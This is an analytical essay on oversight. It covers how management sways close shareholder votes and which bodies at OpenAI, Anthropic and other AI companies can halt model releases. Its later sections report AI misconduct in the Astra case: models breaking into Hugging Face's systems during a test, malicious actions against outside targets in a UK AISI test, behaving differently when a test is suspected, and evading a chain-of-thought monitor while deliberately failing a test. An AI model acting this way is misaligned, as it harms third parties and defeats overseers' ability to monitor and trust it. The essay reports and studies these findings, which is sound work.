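Management can use the extra days to lobby. It can hire a firm to telephone shareholders at $4.50 to $6.50 a call. The company pays for this, while opponents pay for their own campaigns. Management can also send shareholders additional material, and the imbalance in close votes was larger at companies that did. In a sample of very close votes, 40 percent of these documents urged people to vote and 35 percent clarified the proposal or gave new information about it. In 10 percent, management agreed to small changes, such as issuing fewer shares. Shareholders can therefore get part of what they wanted through lobbying, even though the vote is recorded only as an approval.

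More troubling methods are possible, but the evidence for them is weaker. Shareholders accused Hewlett-Packard of threatening to take investment banking business away from Deutsche Bank to win the bank's vote on the purchase of Compaq, but the court did not find enough evidence. Listokin also suggests that vote counters, who work for management, could reject more of the badly completed forms from opponents, but he has little direct evidence.

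Broker votes could also have caused the imbalance. Until 2003, brokers could vote on many pay plans for customers who had sent no instructions, and they nearly always supported management. But the imbalance remained in Babenko and colleagues' data, which come mostly from after that rule changed.

Management can also withdraw a proposal and bring it back later. It withdrew about 8 percent of proposals, but almost half of these were empty items listed as "other business". Withdrawal would remove narrow losses without adding narrow wins. Babenko and colleagues found both too few narrow losses and too many narrow wins, so withdrawals can explain only part of the pattern.

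Companies put forward more proposals after they have performed well, when investors pay less attention to voting and the proxy adviser ISS is more likely to recommend approval.

Votes on shareholders' own proposals, which management opposes, show a similar but smaller imbalance. Listokin found no imbalance in these votes, but *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019) used more recent data and found that management won a disproportionate share of the close ones. It found similar patterns in votes on pay and in director elections.

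The studies also disagree about whether better oversight helps. Listokin found that well-governed companies won close votes as often as others did. Babenko and colleagues estimate that management altered 76 percent of narrow defeats at companies with few institutional investors and 33 percent at companies with many. They also found a larger imbalance where fewer directors were independent. Their results are probably the better guide because they studied about twice as many votes.

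Investors seem to have welcomed the narrow defeat of proposals. In the week or so around the meeting, share prices rose by about 3 to 5 percent when a proposal narrowly failed and fell by about 1 percent when one narrowly passed. This suggests that management was not saving good proposals from poorly informed voters, although the size of the price movements is hard to interpret because management influences which proposals end up on each side.

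Management's control over the agenda and timing changes the result when opinion is closely divided and management can see the count early enough to act on it. Fixing the date of the vote, or keeping the count secret until the end, would remove much of this advantage. Neither would help with proposals that management keeps off the agenda.

### When management may ignore the vote

Say-on-pay votes in the US are advisory, so a company can lose one and pay its chief executive anyway. At Beyond Meat in 2026, 32.1 percent of votes supported the chief executive's pay, which had risen from $5.0 million to $29.8 million in a year, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

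Companies often respond to these votes even when they win. Malenko and Shen cite research showing that about 80 percent of British companies with substantial opposition to their pay plans removed the practices that shareholders disliked. Analysts often consider opposition substantial when it exceeds 20 percent of votes. Studies of American companies have found similar responses, although Babenko and colleagues also cite one that found little effect on pay.

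Part of the pressure from a shareholder vote on pay comes from its possible consequences. If support falls below a certain level, ISS reviews how the company has responded to its shareholders. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* compares companies near that level and finds that those facing a review quickly began talking to shareholders more. The increase was larger where directors were more likely to lose ISS's support in their own elections.

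Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe suggest in *Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance* that an advisory vote on pay works as a regular vote of confidence in the chief executive. They compared companies where shareholder proposals to introduce such votes narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Introducing the votes raised a company's market value by about 5 percent and improved its long-term profits, but hardly changed pay. Bach and Metzger's results cast some doubt on such comparisons, because management may have influenced which proposals passed. The problem may be smaller here, since Babenko and colleagues found an imbalance only in shareholder proposals about governance, not in those about pay.

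A binding vote puts more pressure on management than an advisory one, but also gives it more reason to influence the result. Babenko and colleagues cite an estimate that companies carried out only 31 percent of the advisory shareholder proposals that passed. In *Managerial Response to Shareholder Empowerment*, Cuñat, Lü and Wu (2020) studied changes in state law that made votes on majority-voting proposals binding. Under majority voting, directors need more than half of the votes to be elected. Managers became more likely to introduce majority voting themselves, but they chose versions that left them with more control. In the 2023 version of their paper, Babenko and colleagues also find that managers influence close votes more when the result is binding.

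### Directors who lose an election and stay

Losing an election doesn't necessarily remove a director either. At Cablevision Systems, a cable company controlled by the Dolan family, three directors failed to win a majority in 2010 and again in 2012 but kept their seats. At Hewlett-Packard, every director won a majority in 2013, yet two resigned and a third stepped down as chairman.

Hewlett-Packard is closer to the usual pattern. Aggarwal and colleagues studied 59,568 votes on individual directors between 2003 and 2010 and found that directors with even 30 percent of votes withheld were more likely to leave within a year. Those who stayed often moved to less important positions on the board, and directors who faced opposition later held fewer seats at other companies. The link remained among directors at the same company in the same year, so the tendency of directors to leave troubled companies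 doesn't fully explain it.

Directors in leadership positions drew more opposition but were less likely to leave, perhaps because boards want continuity in those roles. Votes had more effect at companies with large institutional shareholders, but less where those shareholders resembled index funds, which rarely sell. One smaller study that Aggarwal and colleagues discuss found no significant link between votes and departures, so the average effect may not hold everywhere.

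Many companies have adopted majority voting to give these elections more force. A director who does not win a majority then has to offer to resign, but the other directors can usually refuse the resignation. In 2026, Boardroom Alpha counted only 18 directors out of 8,167, or about 0.2 percent, who received less than half of the votes.

An advisory vote changes management's behavior when the voters can follow it with a penalty, such as selling their shares or opposing more directors the next year. A family with a controlling stake has much less to fear from either.

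### Required approval and the right to object

Oversight rules also differ in what happens if the overseer does nothing. If management needs the overseer's approval, the proposal cannot proceed without it, but if the overseer only has a right to object, the proposal goes ahead unless the overseer objects in time.

Shareholder votes have used both approaches, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the holders of 40 out of 100 shares vote for a proposal, the holders of 30 vote against it and the rest don't respond.

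| Treatment of the silent shares | Share in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers vote them for management | 70% | Passes |
| They don't count | 57% | Passes |
| They count as votes against | 40% | Fails |

In Babenko and colleagues' data, 97.0 percent of all proposals passed. When the company counted unvoted shares against the proposal, 91.7 percent passed, compared with roughly 98.7 percent when it did not. When the proposal needed a supermajority, 82.2 percent passed. Different kinds of proposal fall under each rule, so the rules may not explain all of the difference.

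The difference between needing a committee's approval and giving it only a right to object matters most when the committee is short of time or information. Suppose it would turn down 10 bad proposals if it studied them properly, but papers arrive late and it reaches no decision on four of them. Those four have to wait if management needs approval, but go ahead if the committee can only object. Requiring approval also delays good proposals when the committee is slow. But it gives management a reason to deliver papers on time, whereas late papers work in management's favor under a right to object.

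An approval requirement changes outcomes when the overseer is slow, divided or poorly informed, but it makes no difference when a committee always studies the papers and decides on time.

### Final say and the right of appeal

A refusal also has less force if someone else can reverse it. When a board keeps a director whom shareholders have voted out, the board has the final say. Likewise, when a committee's decision goes to the people it is meant to check, they have the final say.

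Sometimes the overseer's side can appeal to a court instead. Managers of the software company Peerless Systems saw that they were about to lose a shareholder vote on issuing stock for an executive option plan. They adjourned the vote, contacted shareholders likely to support them and won. The State of Wisconsin Investment Board sued, and in 2000 a Delaware court held that such conduct breaches management's duty to shareholders unless it has a compelling justification. But the investor had to sue after the vote, and later evidence suggests that the ruling did not end such adjournments.

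An earlier check, on what reaches the ballot, can be more useful. *What else do shareholders want?* (Soltes, Srinivasan and Vijayaraghavan) studied a system in which managers could ask the SEC for permission to leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot. Managers tried to exclude 39 percent of the proposals they received, and the SEC refused in more than a quarter of those cases. Managers would have kept all the contested proposals from a vote if they had had the final say, but 21 percent of those that stayed on the ballot won support from shareholders or the company.

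An appeal works only if someone outside management learns of the decision, is willing to challenge it and can do so before the damage is done. Shareholders in these cases knew what had happened because the proposals and votes were public. When a decision is made in private and is hard to undo, a right of appeal is a poor substitute for a final say beforehand.

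## Who can stop a release at the leading AI companies

Among the leading AI companies, OpenAI has the clearest published rule that lets a body outside management stop a release. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a model that the chief executive wants to launch. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of the company's directors, but its known powers don't include a vote on any particular model. The safety rules that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 left release decisions to people who work for each company.

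The next table shows the formal powers of the main bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What the company must tell it | Power over a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Management | The evidence on models it reviews | Recommends safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's SSC | The foundation's board | Its chair receives what the company's board receives | Can require safeguards or halt the release | Probably the foundation's board |
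| OpenAI's outside assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with each organization | Whatever each agreement covers | Report their findings | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Anthropic's board | The LTBT elects four directors, other stockholders three | Reports from management | General authority over management | Those who elect the directors can replace them |
| LTBT | Its own trustees | Advance notice of certain major actions | Indirect, through the directors it elects | Possibly the founders and employees together |

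### A release at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether a new model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. The SAG sends its recommendations on the model to the company's leadership, and the SSC oversees major releases, as OpenAI (2025) confirmed in an update on its voluntary commitments.

The SAG's role comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote and can change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law and the EU AI Act, has more legal force because breaking it can bring penalties under the Californian law. But according to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out the SAG's responsibility for deciding when a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Bypassing the SAG would therefore break OpenAI's own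 rules, but perhaps not those California can enforce.

The newer framework applies mainly to models OpenAI has released outside the company. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight.

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the Preparedness Framework in September 2026, OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025. The framework therefore predated the company's restructuring and omitted the SSC's agreed power to halt releases. It also had no specific safeguards for models at its highest risk level, "critical", because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. By September, OpenAI had classed a coming model, Astra, as critical for cyberattacks. It had promised in August to update the framework, but until it did, the SAG and the SSC had no published company standard for judging Astra.

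### A power to halt and a right to approve

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it, under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General in October 2025. The memorandum says the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, which implies that the power was not new. The agreement mainly gave the state a way to enforce it. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

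The memorandum also requires a contract between the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The power to halt, by contrast, works like a right to object. OpenAI has not published the contract that would show how the two powers relate. "Effective" might mean that the committee approves each release, or only that the company will not proceed against the committee's wishes.

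The contract would also show which decisions the committee can block. Its mandate, which the foundation's board adopted on 15 September 2024, covers safety and security practices in both "model development and deployment". That could include a training run, or a model that only OpenAI's staff use. But the committee's explicit power to halt applies only to releases, so even a firm veto over public launches might give it no say over a dangerous model used only inside the company. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never explained what counts as a safety and security decision, and asks whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

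### The overlap between OpenAI's two boards

Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. This control comes from a special class of shares, so it doesn't depend on the foundation's 26 percent stake. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or, in most cases, create new shares that can vote on directors. The foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. The Attorney General can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review such a change.

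These safeguards work better against outside investors than against the directors themselves. Until September 2026, every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the company's board. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, had joined both boards in July. Nubank and BNY are both significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

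The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board, and a board can normally change or dissolve its own committees. Because of the overlap, the people who could weaken the SSC are mostly the people who oversee the company's business. The foundation must tell the Attorney General before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need consent. But taking away the committee's power to halt releases would break OpenAI's promise that the committee will keep it, and the state could go to court.

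Directors who serve on both boards must complete annual training on their duties to each. The company's directors must also consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters, so both boards should legally make these decisions on the same basis. This rule is hard to enforce because a director worried about revenue can nearly always give a mission-related reason for going ahead.

### The seats of Kolter and Christiano

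Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. The foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

With Christiano's appointment, OpenAI met a Delaware condition about seven weeks before the deadline. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. California's version calls for "at least one current" foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano counts if "current" means serving at the deadline, which seems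 the more natural reading, but not if it means already a director in October 2025.

Not For Private Gain complained that Kolter was the only director without a seat on both boards, but the new director also sits on only one. His arrival changes the committee more than the board. All SSC members are foundation directors, so before September every member except Kolter must also have been a company director. Now two members are not, though the others can outvote them unless the committee is very small.

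Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior and results they can verify.

### What the SSC learns, and who works for it

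Kolter has a right to all the information that the company's board regularly receives, and to anything else it receives about AI safety and security. But if executives keep a problem from that board, the memorandum doesn't clearly entitle Kolter to hear about it either. Besides the briefings before major releases, OpenAI promised in 2024 to send the committee reports on how released models were being monitored.

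The foundation has strong formal rights to staff and resources. The company must provide, free of charge, the employees, research, models and technical tools that the foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

It is less clear whether the foundation has used this right for oversight. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the foundation had hired people to make grants. The foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk v. Altman that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

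A year earlier, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the SSC, particularly if it could hire staff. He later helped write the critical review. The committee may be borrowing company employees without announcing it, but those employees would be checking their own managers' work.

The SSC doesn't have to publish its decisions. The company must report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked it to include when and how the committee used its powers, but the memorandum doesn't require that. The Attorney General's office may know more than the public does through private meetings. Members of a foundation committee on mission and strategy must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior company figures must be available every quarter.

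### The Mission Advisory Council

OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council, whose powers are less clear. After OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told all three bodies that they were writing because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety". They didn't explain what the council could decide or who appointed its members. Its name suggests an advisory role, and the letter is no evidence that the council can stop a release.

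### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations whose staff would examine its work from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors each have a limited task and can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems.

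Apollo Research has the broadest arrangement of the four. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. The team will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether they would be visible in a model's reasoning.

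METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

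OpenAI's terms include procedures for oversight and dispute resolution, and rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Disputes are most likely to be about what an assessor may publish, and Apollo Research has explained how its agreement handles two such disputes.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, even when that material is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

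Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Many safety researchers think these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that they lack employee-level access and that Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than assessment. He also noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a separate agreement with the White House and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

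The criticism of access seems right, since an employee can follow a suspicion from one project to another, while an assessor must stay within an agreed scope. The first assessments also concentrate on training and internal use, so they may not produce a finding in time for a particular launch. They could still make it harder for management to mislead the SSC, provided the committee sees the full findings before OpenAI removes anything.

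### How Anthropic elects its directors

Anthropic's structure influences releases through the choice of directors. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, sets out five classes of common stock. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single share that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the remaining votes are divided among the other classes.

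The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything else, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public investors share the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they own. Another class of shares, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, carries votes only where the law requires them. Employees other than the co-founders receive shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

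The founders' share has no financial value, and new stock can't dilute it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, and could give away more without losing a say in how the share is voted. A majority of the seven founders must agree on each vote. If they can't, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's, so the public in effect decides. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

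*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held the board seats on 7 October, shortly before the company filed its prospectus.

| Seats | Who elected them | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | LTBT | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and a vacancy |
| 2 | Common stockholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| 1 | Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi |

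Since the listing, the founders' 50.1 percent has been enough to fill all three seats outside the trust's control. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors.

### Vacancies and ties at Anthropic

Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust had chosen for Anthropic's board, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The vacancy mattered because it left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

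If the three directors from the trust had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote, and the release could have gone ahead. With a fourth director from the trust who also wanted the delay, it would have passed by four votes to three. The trust had lacked that majority for five months because it had not filled the seat, which was its responsibility.

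These rules come from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the listing, and loops expected the company to amend it again. Even with a full board, the trust loses its majority if one of its four directors sides with the founders. Those directors are free to disagree with the trust, whose main remedy is to replace them.

### Who can decide a release at Anthropic

Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him, "I don't think I've seen any explicit mandate" that the question go to the board. As in any corporation, the board can instruct management to hold a model back, but that general authority doesn't require management to ask the board before each release.

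Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version adopted in October 2024 let the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, decide whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither body had to approve it. A director who objected would have needed to persuade a majority of the board to intervene before the launch.

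Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and it receives regular safety briefings. These rights could help it notice a problem, but they don't let it hold back a model.

The trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions. The examples loops gives include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. In 2023, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described the notice right as covering board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organization, which might not include an ordinary model launch. If a launch did qualify, the trust could urge its directors to object or replace them with people who would, though replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch that is a few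 days away.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative was the chair, and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. None of the four trustees is chiefly known as an AI safety researcher, which supports his view. But a trust that picks directors may need good judgment of people more than technical skill. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character and noted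 that the founders had helped select the first trustees.

### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust came before the prospectus, from AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices. The site argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It also complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

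Anthropic, however, said it created the trust to make directors accountable to someone besides stockholders. In a more recent announcement, it said the trust also advises the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of advanced AI.

Since the listing, the criticism largely no longer applies to outside investors. They can't win an ordinary vote against the founders, and Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock. The trust also now has its majority of board seats, which in 2023 was still planned and depended on time passing or on fundraising. According to loops, nothing in the pre-listing certificate let other stockholders override the trust. Converting its special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock.

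The danger that stockholders could overrule the trust now comes from insiders. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic gave employees a special class of stock, and why the prospectus says that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors. On this reading, the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, so the employees could decide a dispute over who should be a director. They might side with the trust if they shared the trustees' worries about safety, but they also work for the founders and often own shares whose value depends on successful releases.

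The complaint about secrecy was partly out of date by the end of October, because the prospectus disclosed how the founders' share votes and when it ends, neither of which had been clear before. Three weeks earlier, loops had found that two important documents were still private: the trust agreement, which probably sets out how others can dissolve the trust, and a voting agreement, which might restrict which directors the trust can elect. Outsiders need both documents to know whether the trust could survive a serious conflict with the founders.

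The remaining complaint is that Anthropic has never shown the trust doing something stockholders dislike. Anthropic could answer this in a prospectus only by describing a case where the trust did so.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

At the other leading companies, the safety rules published in 2025 left the decision to management. Google DeepMind named several internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, that could review the company's plan when a model reached a warning threshold. At Microsoft, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision on deploying a model with dangerous capabilities. At Meta, a leadership team could ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. xAI planned to make "risk owners" within the company responsible for particular dangers.

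These bodies are closer to OpenAI's SAG than to its SSC, because their members are employees who answer to the company's chief executive. Google's councils may have more practical influence than the SAG if executives routinely follow them. But the rules give no outside body a vote on releases and don't require the companies to publish a refusal.

The parent companies' boards can still intervene, as Anthropic's can, because directors have authority over management. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of shareholder votes, so directors who stopped a release could lose their seats at the next election. Meta's Oversight Board has no authority over the release of AI models.

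## Releases delayed, limited or cancelled, and who decided

AI companies have held back at least five models over safety or security since July 2025. No public evidence links any of the five decisions to a board-level body. One followed a request from the US government, and the companies have not said who internally made the other four.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of a model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and retrain it to ignore its safety training, and the company can't take the weights back. On 11 July, a few days before the planned release, Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He didn't know how long this would take. The model, gpt-oss, came out on 5 August, about three weeks late.

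Altman did not mention a failed test. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker might achieve. According to OpenAI's documentation, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed this work and concluded that even the retrained version stayed below the company's "High" risk level.

The SAG therefore took part in the review, but it isn't public who first asked for the delay. It could have been the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which had been able to delay releases since September 2024.

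### Mythos and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, to selected organizations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. When a safer version followed in June, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The article doesn't identify who at Anthropic made the decision or mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

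OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request. This is the only one of the five cases known to have started outside the company. OpenAI still had to agree, because the government had made a request rather than given an order.

The government had no settled procedure for such requests. In August, Axios reported that the administration had just briefed some companies on a framework for evaluating models before release. Companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would carry it out or what the government hoped to learn from it.

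### How OpenAI slowed Astra

OpenAI slowed its next model, Astra, partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking a difficult cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access, and then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.

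The second reason was Astra's own ability. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

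The rest of the slowdown went as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| 18 August | The largest planned training run was on hold, and many other uses of Astra remained paused |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

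The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so the length of the delay is unclear. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release. This suggests that the government did not ask for the delay.

The announcements attribute all these decisions to "we". Part of the slowdown came from the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework did not yet specify those safeguards, so OpenAI had to work out during the pause what would justify ending it, and then judged for itself whether it had done enough.

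OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. The cost and delays make it unlikely that the pause was only for show, but we can't tell from them whether the SAG, the SSC or the executives insisted on it.

OpenAI did identify who can stop a particular training run or test. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the model's work. This power does not cover the decision to release a model.

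### The evidence for and against releasing Astra

A model is rated Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

The evidence that Astra had reached this level was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra succeeded on 31.5 percent of those attempts, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

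OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real software on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual defenses. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

An outside tester, the security company Irregular, got a somewhat milder result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. The results may differ because of the targets chosen or the time allowed. OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating anyway, so the disagreement didn't weaken the safeguards.

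The case for releasing Astra rested on two kinds of safeguard, one of which was meant to prevent misuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber assistance that attackers had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside groups looked for ways around the full set of protections and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

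The other kind was meant to stop Astra from causing harm on its own. OpenAI set up a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with extremely difficult tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into a nearby system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked that system in about 55 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

Results from outside the company were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity test where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in two of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI was unsure how it would behave in a real one.

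Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long Astra was allowed to think, its reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of bad behavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

Astra was also harder to monitor than earlier models. AI companies look for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When OpenAI told Astra to fail a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught it less than 11 percent of the time. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time.

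OpenAI released Astra despite this because its tests showed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. This argument assumes that Astra's good behavior in tests can be trusted, which Apollo had questioned. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to explain more fully that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. It would be useful to know whether anyone on the SSC raised this point before the launch.

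OpenAI also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model will behave well. It did not publish the limit or name the body that would enforce it.

### Limits on who could use Astra

OpenAI restricted the September release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first offer the model only to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses, and compared this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

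Astra's most advanced cyber abilities went first to a small group of testers, and then to approved security workers through a program called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 92 percent of requests to build a demonstration attack with Daybreak Blue access, compared with 2.4 percent with ordinary access.

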